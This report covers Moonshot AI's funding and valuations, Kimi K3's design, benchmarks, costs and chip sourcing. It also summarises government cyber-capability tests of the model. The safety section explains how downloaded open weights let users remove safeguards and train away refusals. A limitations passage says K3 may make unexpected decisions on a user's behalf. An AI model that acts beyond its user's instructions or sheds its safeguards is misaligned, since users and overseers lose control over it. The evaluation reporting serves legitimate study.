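Dividing a valuation by annualised revenue shows how much investors paid for each dollar of current sales:

| Period | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.3 billion | Under $10 million (actual revenue for 2025) | Over 430 |
| February to early March 2026 | $10 billion (sought) | $100 million | 100 |
| Mid-March | $18 billion (sought) | $100 million | 180 |
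| May | $20 billion | $200 million | 100 |
| Mid-June | $20 billion | $300 million | 67 |

The first row uses a full year's revenue, so it overstates the ratio for a company that was growing quickly at the end of that year. The Series C was probably still the most expensive of these deals relative to sales, although its valuation was by far the lowest. Its investors were paying for research and staff when the company had hardly any business.

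After that, the ratio of valuation to revenue kept returning to about 100. The March price was a higher multiple when it was set, but revenue had doubled by the time investors agreed to it in May. In June, Moonshot opened a round at $31.5 billion before new money, or 105 times revenue. The true ratios were somewhat lower, because each revenue figure is a threshold that Moonshot had already passed.

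Zhipu traded at far higher multiples of revenue. On 6 May it was worth about $53 billion, or roughly 500 times its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan, and The Bamboo Works calculates that it briefly traded at more than 1,000 times. The comparison favors Moonshot because its multiple is based on its best recent month of revenue multiplied by twelve, while Zhipu's is based on revenue for all of 2025. If Moonshot's revenue over the twelve months to May was about $50 million, which is a guess from the monthly figures, investors valued the company at 400 times that.

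### Was the price justified?

Whether $20 billion was reasonable depends on how large Moonshot can become. Suppose the May investors wanted a return of 25% a year for five years. The company would then have to be worth $61 billion in 2031:

$20 billion × 1.25⁵ ≈ $61 billion

If buyers at that point paid ten times revenue, which is high but not absurd for a mature company, Moonshot would need annual revenue of $6.1 billion. That is about twenty times June's rate and would require growth of 83% a year. Issuing new shares before then would raise the target.

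Revenue of $6.1 billion is conceivable for a company that had just tripled its sales in little more than three months, but Moonshot could not reach it in China alone. Zhipu's prospectus quotes a forecast that the Chinese market for large language models will reach 101 billion yuan, or about $14 billion, in 2030. Moonshot would need over 40% of that market, while Zhipu, the largest independent developer, had 6.6% in 2024. MiniMax's prospectus forecasts a world market of $206.5 billion by 2029, of which $6.1 billion is only 3%. Companies commission such forecasts to help sell their shares, so both may be too high, but the difference between them explains why investors cared so much about overseas revenue.

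Optimists could also point to the US company Anthropic, which DoNews notes had just raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, 48 times Moonshot's. If Moonshot's models were only months behind and it captured even a few per cent of the same demand, a $20 billion valuation would look cheap. TMTPost compares Moonshot's revenue curve with Anthropic's in its early days, when developers' API use was driving growth.

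Revenue from running models can leave very little profit, which weakens this argument. Few buyers would pay ten times revenue for a business with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 10%. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu's gross margin was 59% on software it installed on customers' own computers, but slightly below zero on its cloud services, which are much closer to Moonshot's API business. MiniMax's overall margin was 23%. Moonshot has not published its own margin. It probably pays a commission when it sells through other companies' platforms, and any cloud provider can undercut it because its models are open-weight.

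The swings in the listed shares supported those who saw a bubble. Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993 in late May, for a market value of more than HK$880 billion (Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation*, 2026). By 12 June they had fallen to HK$1,097, while MiniMax had lost more than half its value. Ten days later, after launching a new model, Zhipu closed at HK$2,410 and was worth HK$1 trillion, or $128 billion (Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion*, 2026). The closing price was almost 21 times the IPO price. It is hard to believe that Zhipu's future earnings nearly halved and then more than doubled within four weeks, even if a good model can change a company's prospects.

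A shortage of tradable shares probably made these swings worse. Zhipu's IPO sold only 8.5% of the company, and some of that went to cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before an IPO opens and agree not to sell for a set period. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) links the June fall to the approaching end of that period in early July. When few shares can trade, a small number of eager buyers can set the price for the whole company, and Moonshot's investors were using that price as a guide.

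Moonshot's valuation did not fall in June, but its shares were not being traded daily. A private company's valuation changes only when it agrees a new funding round, and a company in Moonshot's position can wait to raise money until the market improves.

The bubble argument explains the February price better than the May one. When Moonshot began asking for $10 billion, K2.5 had been on sale for three weeks at most and the rivals' shares had quadrupled since January, so market enthusiasm probably accounted for most of the increase. By May, investors had several months of sales to examine, and MiniMax's shares had stopped rising. Investors paying 100 times revenue still had almost no protection if growth slowed, and Moonshot's next model would have to sustain that growth.

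## Kimi K3 and its successor: what was built and how it performs

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, six and a half months after Yang Zhilin told his staff that the Series C would speed up the model's development. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and native vision, meaning the same network handles text, images and video. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 1 million tokens. The largest Chinese models before it, from Meituan and DeepSeek, had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

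K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, more than three times as many as K2, so each token takes over three times as much arithmetic. Moonshot made two main design changes to save computation and memory elsewhere.

### Kimi Delta Attention: a memory that does not grow

Ordinary attention heads, like K2's, score a new token's query against the key of every earlier token. They then add up the earlier tokens' values, a third list of numbers for each token, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. Every key and value therefore has to stay in memory. The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons in each head, and the millionth needs about a million.

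Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces this growing store with a table of 128 rows and 128 columns for each head. The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes what happens when a new token arrives:

1. **Forget.** The network multiplies each row by a number between 0 and 1, so old information fades, faster in some rows than in others.
2. **Erase.** It looks up the value that the table now returns for the new token's key, and removes some or all of it.
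3. **Write.** It stores the new value under that key.
4. **Read.** It multiplies the table by the token's query to get the output.

The second and third steps fit into one formula, in which β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one:

new table = faded table + β × key × (new value − value now returned for that key)

Suppose a computer program sets a variable to 5 and later to 8, and the network stores both under the same key. A simpler method that only added values would return 13. KDA might first fade the 5 to 4.5. With β = 1 it then adds 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, and the table returns 8. With β = 0.5 it would add half as much and return 6.25. (Real values are lists of 128 numbers, but the principle is the same.)

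Such a table cannot store a million tokens exactly. After 128 tokens some keys must overlap, and the values stored under similar keys begin to mix. K3 therefore uses KDA in only 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use ordinary attention, in the same compressed form as K2. Those 24 layers preserve exact recall over the whole text, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a program for running large models.

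By codepointer's figures, 93 layers of ordinary compressed attention would use about 107 kilobytes of memory per token, while K3 uses 28 kilobytes per token plus a fixed 232 megabytes per conversation. A full context window therefore takes about 29 gigabytes instead of 112. One 80-gigabyte H800 chip could hold two such conversations with K3's design but not even one with ordinary compressed attention, though the model itself needs many more chips. K3's design takes more memory for texts under about 2,900 tokens, so the saving matters for agents and long documents but not for short chats.

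Moonshot also tested whether K3 can use that much text. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2% when the software condensed its working text after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when it kept everything up to 1 million. This is a fairly weak test of the attention design, because the 24 ordinary layers may have done most of the recall and many questions may not have needed more than 300,000 tokens. codepointer, however, treats it as a direct test.

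### Attention Residuals: choosing among earlier layers

KDA changes how information passes between tokens. Attention Residuals (AttnRes) changes how it passes from layer to layer for a single token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, and the next layer receives that total. By the ninetieth layer, an early result is one of so many additions that it may hardly count. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, the Moonshot paper that introduced the method, call this dilution. They replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

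ordinary input = v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …

AttnRes input = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here v₀ is the token's starting representation, the other v's are the results of earlier layers, and the weights a₀, a₁, ... add up to 1. Sebastian Raschka, in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, describes how the network computes the weights. Each layer learns a query, which is a list of numbers. The network multiplies this query by each earlier result to get a score, then turns the scores into weights with the same exponential function that ordinary attention uses. If three earlier results score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. The queries start at zero, so all results have equal weight until training changes the queries.

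Keeping every earlier layer's result for every token would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups its layers into seven blocks of 12 and a final block of nine, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. Layers add up their results in the usual way within a block, and later layers can weight each block's total differently. Layer 90 can therefore give extra weight to the first 12 layers together, but not to layer 1 alone.

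Raschka estimates that AttnRes adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% when the model is in use. Moonshot's figures, relayed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the gain in training efficiency at about 25%. That means reaching the same quality with a fifth less computation, which easily outweighs the overhead. Moonshot tested the method by training two 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, one with AttnRes and one without. The AttnRes version matched or beat the other on every test, though Raschka calls the improvements modest.

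### More experts, and nine models merged into one

K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, plus two that all tokens share. K2 used eight of 384. With so many experts, a few can end up with most of the tokens while the rest learn little, and the chips that hold the busy experts delay all the other chips. DeepSeek raised or lowered each expert's score by a small fixed step until the loads evened out. With nearly 900 experts, such steps either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead uses one batch of scores to calculate how much to adjust each expert's score so that the expert receives its fair share of tokens, and applies the correction in a single step.

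The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that the new design, data and training methods together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. codepointer explains that K3 reaches K2's prediction error with 40% of the FLOP, according to curves that Moonshot fitted to its own training runs.

After this main stage, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of effort. It then distilled them into a single model, which wrote its own answers and had them rated token by token by the version that matched the task. The nine versions were Moonshot's own models, whereas the distillation accusations from US officials and rivals concern American models.

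To train and test K3 as an agent, Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could run programs. The sandboxes spent up to 98% of their time waiting for the model's next step, so Moonshot's software paused them during the waits. Late in development, an early version of K3 was writing most of the team's kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips.

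### How close K3 came to the American models

The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. K3 placed third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The best earlier open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had 51. K3 also reached first place, with a score of 1,679, on WebDev Arena, a front-end coding leaderboard where people compare web pages made by two models without knowing which model made which. According to genaiassembling, no open-weight model had led the leaderboard before. The votes measure which page people prefer, so a model can rank first without being better at long or difficult programming work.

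Moonshot AI's model card for K3 covers many more tests. These are some of the scores, most of them in per cent:

| Test | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long programming projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |
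| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |

K3 beat GLM-5.2 on every test that both models took. It came first among all the models on 11 of the 35 non-vision tests. Its clearest weaknesses were in physics, expert knowledge and operating a computer. codepointer writes that K3 trailed both Anthropic and OpenAI by wide margins on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, but on Humanity's Last Exam it was only one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol without tools and two points behind with them.

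Some of K3's wins are less clear than they look. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" in 35% of the tasks, which apparently means a less capable model took over when a safeguard was triggered. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also used a version of the test that it had adjusted for a different type of Nvidia chip, the H20.

K3 was also less of a bargain than its price per token suggests. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $4 for its own K2.6. K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, but that output still cost about three times as much. Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost of $0.94 per task, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about three times GLM-5.2's $0.32.

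For long coding sessions, the price of input matters more. Moonshot charges $3 per million new input tokens but $0.30 per million for those its servers have already processed and stored. According to codepointer, an agent's typical request contains 400,000 tokens from earlier in the session and 4,000 new ones. This input costs about 13 cents if the earlier tokens are stored and $1.21 if they aren't. Moonshot reports that over 90% of input in coding work comes from storage.

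In Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. If that rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, K3 gave wrong answers to about 28% of all questions (51% of the remaining 54%), and K2.6 to about 26% (39% of 67%). This would mean that when K3 did not produce the correct answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined to answer.

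Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on the first day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability. Moonshot's own list of limitations partly supports this. K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and its output can become very unstable if a user switches to it from another model mid-session. The company also admits a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

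### Did K3 meet the aim in Yang's letter?

In December, Yang had wanted K3 to catch up with the world's leading models in pre-training. It nearly did on the overall index, finishing two and three points behind the two leaders. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post that K3 "still trails" both leaders.

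Pre-training is harder to judge because no published test isolates it. Coding and agent scores depend heavily on the reinforcement learning that follows. Expert-knowledge questions answered without tools probably depend more on pre-training, and on one exam of this kind K3 scored about the same as OpenAI but ten points below Anthropic. This suggests Moonshot had caught up with one of the two leading companies in pre-training, though a single exam is weak evidence.

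### Falling shares and a shortage of capacity

On 17 July technology shares fell in Asia and the United States. Gordon reports these changes, with the American figures taken at 2 p.m. in New York instead of at the close:

| Company or index | Change on 17 July |
|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Almost −30% |
| SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI | −9.0% |
| TSMC, the leading chipmaker | −7% |
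| Meta | Over −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −1.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.0% |

K3 cannot explain all of this, because a sell-off in chip shares had already begun. American shares also fell much less than in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 helped wipe about 17% off Nvidia's value in a day. Some investors may have misread Moonshot's results. Gordon's article says that, by Moonshot's account, K3 "substantially" outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot wrote that about only one test, in which models sped up kernels.

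Investors apparently reasoned that if a Chinese start-up could nearly match the leaders on a smaller budget, American companies might not need to spend so much on chips. K3 is an odd basis for that conclusion, because it takes three times as much arithmetic per token as K2 and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. The fall in Zhipu's shares makes more sense, because K3 had just overtaken Zhipu's best model and the shares were already volatile.

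On 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing capacity. K3 was part of the reason, since the same chips could serve less than a third as many tokens as with K2. Lack of money was probably not the cause, because the company had just raised $2 billion. Buying and installing chips takes more than a few weeks, especially in China under US export controls.

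Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised, so people it lacked the capacity to serve could use K3 through other companies. The licence allows commercial use with some restrictions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. The model takes up 1.4 terabytes, at about half a byte per parameter, as in K2 Thinking.

### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It is K3 with further training after the pre-training stage. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives Artificial Analysis's results for both:

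| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23% | 25% |

K3 scored 57 points in July but has 44 here, almost certainly because the firm changed its index in between. The two scores are not comparable, and K3 did not get worse.

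K3.1 Pro ranked fourth overall, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its scores rose steeply on tasks that require a model to carry out a series of actions and check and correct its work, but hardly at all in physics and scientific programming. This pattern is consistent with more reinforcement learning on top of the same pre-training. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% on a test of scientific work in a command line, against 63.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot will probably need a new base model to close that gap.

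The company cut its prices by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half of what Opus 5.5 cost. It also offered a faster version at twice those prices.

The launch also drew allegations from users of the social network X that influencers had been paid to promote the model. Franzen's article mentions the allegations without confirming them. Such payments could not have changed Artificial Analysis's test results, but they would be a reason to discount enthusiastic posts about the model.

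Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* treated it as the best open-weight model and put it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The estimate uses Artificial Analysis scores, which reward the agent work that K3.1 Pro does well, so the lag is probably longer in scientific reasoning. The estimate also leaves out American companies' unreleased models.

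### Safety tests and what open weights mean for safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had evaluated K2 Thinking, tested K3 together before Moonshot released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the launch. CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but those results stayed inside the government for months, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security.

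In the first test, models tried to turn 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without help once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attack, so a real network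 would usually be harder to attack.

K3 was weaker than the American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers use those models with filters that block many such requests, so the comparison may make K3 look less risky than it is in practice.

Even good safeguards would not hold once the weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can check requests and answers with separate software, suspend an account or correct the model later. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the checks and train the model to stop refusing. CAISI also noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Moonshot cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. K3's size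 offers some protection against casual misuse, since running it without any outside checks requires a large group of chips, but a criminal group with money could rent them.

Open weights also help defenders, who can study the model closely and use it on confidential systems without sending data to an outside company. How much this helps depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones, because defenders with access to a better closed model can find weaknesses first. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes a UK AISI analysis which found that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed during the year.

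The July assessment covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how K3 handles dangerous questions about other subjects, such as biology. It is also out of date for Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reportedly chose to limit that model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, yet it scored 95% on the security test CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from K3's 58%, and 64% on Artificial Analysis's broader Cyber Index, up from 41%. The higher scores don't rule out such a limit, because defenders also find and reproduce weaknesses, and Moonshot may have restricted only later stages of an attack. But users of the weights may be able to remove a limit added in training by training the model further.

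### How much of K3 did the Series C pay for?

Moonshot has not published the cost of K3 or the number of tokens it trained on. The earlier formula still gives a range for the main training run. With 104 billion active parameters, and the same assumptions about chip speed and rental price as for K2, it would have cost:

| Training tokens | Training compute | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Share of the $500 million |
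|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $13 million | 3% |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $26 million | 5% |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $43 million | 9% |

These prices are for the H800. Which chips Moonshot used for K3 is disputed, and other chips would change the cost. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed instead of 40% and cost $3 an hour, the highest figure would double to $87 million, still about a sixth of the Series C.

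The gain in efficiency also let Moonshot get more from its money. Even with no more tokens than K2, K3's run would have used 3.25 times as much computation, and each FLOP achieved as much as 2.5 on K2's design. Getting that result from the old design would have taken about eight times as much computation as K2's run. Moonshot had developed part of this advantage before the Series C, having tested KDA in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, in October 2025. The AttnRes paper followed in March 2026.

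Final training runs are the smaller part of the cost. Reinforcement learning may not have added much. According to codepointer's account of the technical report, an experiment with million-token contexts fitted on a few hundred chips, and 500 chips cost about $720,000 a month at $2 an hour each. The cost of failed experiments, test models, data and staff is unknown. The company's total spending between January and the launch is an upper estimate. At 5 billion yuan a year, the highest rate considered earlier, it would have spent about $380 million in those six and a half months, which the Series C could have covered.

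Moonshot pooled the Series C with its other cash. It ended 2025 with about $1.4 billion, including the Series C, and raised at least $700 million more in February. The $2 billion from the May round came too late to contribute much to K3, given the lag Epoch AI assumes between spending and release. The Series C made up 24% of the roughly $2.1 billion available in time. If K3 cost $200 million to develop, for example, the Series C's proportional share would be about $48 million.

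Moonshot could probably have built K3 without the round. It would still have had around $900 million at the end of December, more than twice the upper estimate of what it spent before the launch. But the risk would have been greater, because the company had to choose K3's size and reserve chips before it knew how well K2.5 would sell or whether investors would return in February. With the extra $500 million, it could afford to be wrong about both.

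## Where the computing power came from, and what US officials and rivals allege

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the $500 million Series C would pay for 250 million chip-hours, or about 28,500 Nvidia H800 chips rented for a year. US export controls limit which advanced chips a Chinese company can buy, so Moonshot could not simply order that many. A White House official has accused the company of breaking those controls, and he and Anthropic have accused it of copying from American models.

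### What the money buys

With each chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, the total is:

250 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 120 times the computation in K2's main training run and 12 to 36 times K3's, depending on how many tokens K3 trained on.

Buying servers instead of renting them would have given Moonshot fewer chips, but for longer. In a recent deal, the Beijing company Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) to buy 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). The loan works out to about $940,000 per server, and the price was probably higher, since banks rarely lend the full cost. A server like this normally holds eight chips, each about 2.25 times as fast as an H800 at 16-bit arithmetic.

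| Use of $500 million | Chips | Equivalent in H800s | Time to match one year of the rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent H800s at $2 an hour | 28,500 for one year | 28,500 | 1 year |
| Buy B300 servers at $940,000 | 4,300 | 9,600 | 3 years |
| Buy them at half that price | 8,500 | 19,200 | 18 months |

The last row is a guess at what a buyer might pay where export controls do not push up the price. Owners also pay for electricity, networking and a building, so the real break-even points come later. Renting suited a company that wanted to release K3 within months.

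Moonshot must also pay for the computation to serve users. Answering a user takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, so serving users takes as much computation as the main training run once they have used three times as many tokens as the model trained on. If K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens and its users needed a hypothetical 1 trillion a day, that would happen after 90 days. A trillion tokens a day would keep about 6,000 H800s busy, at $105 million a year. In practice it would take more chips, because chips that write text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

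Moonshot looked for computing capacity in Europe, mainly to run models, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

### How a Chinese company can get chips

The United States has restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese developers still have several sources of computing power.

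| Source | Position under US rules | What connects it to Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Older stock | Lawful if sold before the bans | K2 trained on H800s |
| Chips made for China, such as the H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 | Moonshot adapted one K3 test to the H20 |
| Licensed sales of stronger chips, such as the H200 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | Nothing public |
| Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend | Controls on manufacturing limit the supply | Nothing public |
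| Rented capacity in China | Depends on how the chips got there | Alibaba's cloud; a disputed B300 contract |
| Rented capacity abroad | Licence needed for large amounts since November 2026 | Thailand (alleged), Indonesia (cancelled), Europe (sought) |

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export rules by slowing the links between chips. The US barred its export to China in October 2023, when Moonshot was seven months old and had not yet raised its first $1 billion. Moonshot therefore probably rented most of the H800s that trained K2 from a company that had bought them before the ban, perhaps Alibaba.

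The H20, Nvidia's next version for China, has only about 15% of the H800's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but more memory. It is poor for training but reasonable for serving users. The H200 is about as fast as the H800 and has much more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, which includes the B300 and GB300, is faster still, and the US requires a licence to sell it to Chinese companies.

Some chips also reach China illegally. Stan relays an estimate by SemiAnalysis that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of them.

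Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Moonshot would have had to get around both Chinese import controls and American export controls to obtain Blackwell servers.

### The rules in force and how they changed

US policy moved in both directions during 2025 and 2026:

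| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration tells Nvidia it will grant H20 licences |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government |
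| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| May 2026 | A memo reaffirms the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote access and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 decision came about three weeks before the Series C closed. Investors could reasonably have expected chips to soon become easier to get, but they had already agreed on the price.

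Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on chips it was not allowed to buy. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, calls this a loophole, since US law did not restrict cloud providers from selling computing to Chinese customers. (Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.) In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, announced the rule meant to close the loophole.

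The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Moonshot's Cayman Islands parent does not exempt it, because its headquarters are in Beijing. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

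H800: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is only about 220 chips for the B300, which scores about 54,000 because it is very fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Moonshot could rent 28,500 H800s with the Series C money, which is 37 times the limit for that chip. The bureau adds up chips across data centres that operate as one system, so splitting a training run between linked sites does not avoid the limit.

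Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned operators. The bureau cites the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that they must also identify their end users.

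Moonshot felt the effect within days. It dropped a $150 million deal, equal to 30% of the Series C, to use Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. If the forecast is right, chips abroad supplied a large part of Moonshot's computing power, although a company facing new restrictions has some reason to stress the damage.

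### Did Moonshot train K3 on banned chips?

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation in a post on X on 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states this as fact in its headline, but Kratsios wrote "likely", and the quoted passage does not name K3.

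The ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies covers the servers that Moonshot allegedly acquired, but renting GB300s from someone else's data centre in Thailand may have been legal in July, if Hess is right about the law before November. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, so the government may argue that some were never allowed.

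Kratsios reportedly published no documents to support the chip claims. The Information provided better support later in July, when it cited three people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. The published summary does not give the Blackwells' share of the work or their location. Two of the three people also said that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for future models such as K4, which would be significantly larger than K3.

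Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia replied to requests for comment on Kratsios's post. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Stan (2026), in *White House*, presents this as disagreement with Kratsios, but Huang's argument was about policy and doesn't address which chips Moonshot used.

In November Bloomberg found financing documents for the B300 servers that Lingmeixin had bought with its bank loan. They describe an August contract for Moonshot to rent all 32 servers, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Lingmeixin, which describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones, had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents do not show how that company got them.

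Moonshot disputes the documents. It told Bloomberg that it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had not taken part in or approved the financing. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Someone may have corrected a false entry or removed an embarrassing one. Lingmeixin had used the contract as security for its loan, so it had a motive to name a well-known customer, but a bank would normally check a contract of that size. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they did not do business with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US export licence.

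Even if the contract is real, it does not show how Moonshot trained K3, which came out a month earlier. The servers would also be far too few to train it. Assuming 30 trillion training tokens, 256 B300s running at 40% of their peak speed would have needed more than two and a half years for K3's main run. They would be more useful for experiments or for serving customers.

Whoever the customer was, Bloomberg estimated the rent at 350% above the going US rate, or 4.5 times as much. At that markup, $500 million would rent only as much computing power as $111 million does in the United States. Export controls can therefore hurt a company even if it gets the chips, by raising the price it pays. The markup applies to Blackwells, however, and older chips in China may cost much less.

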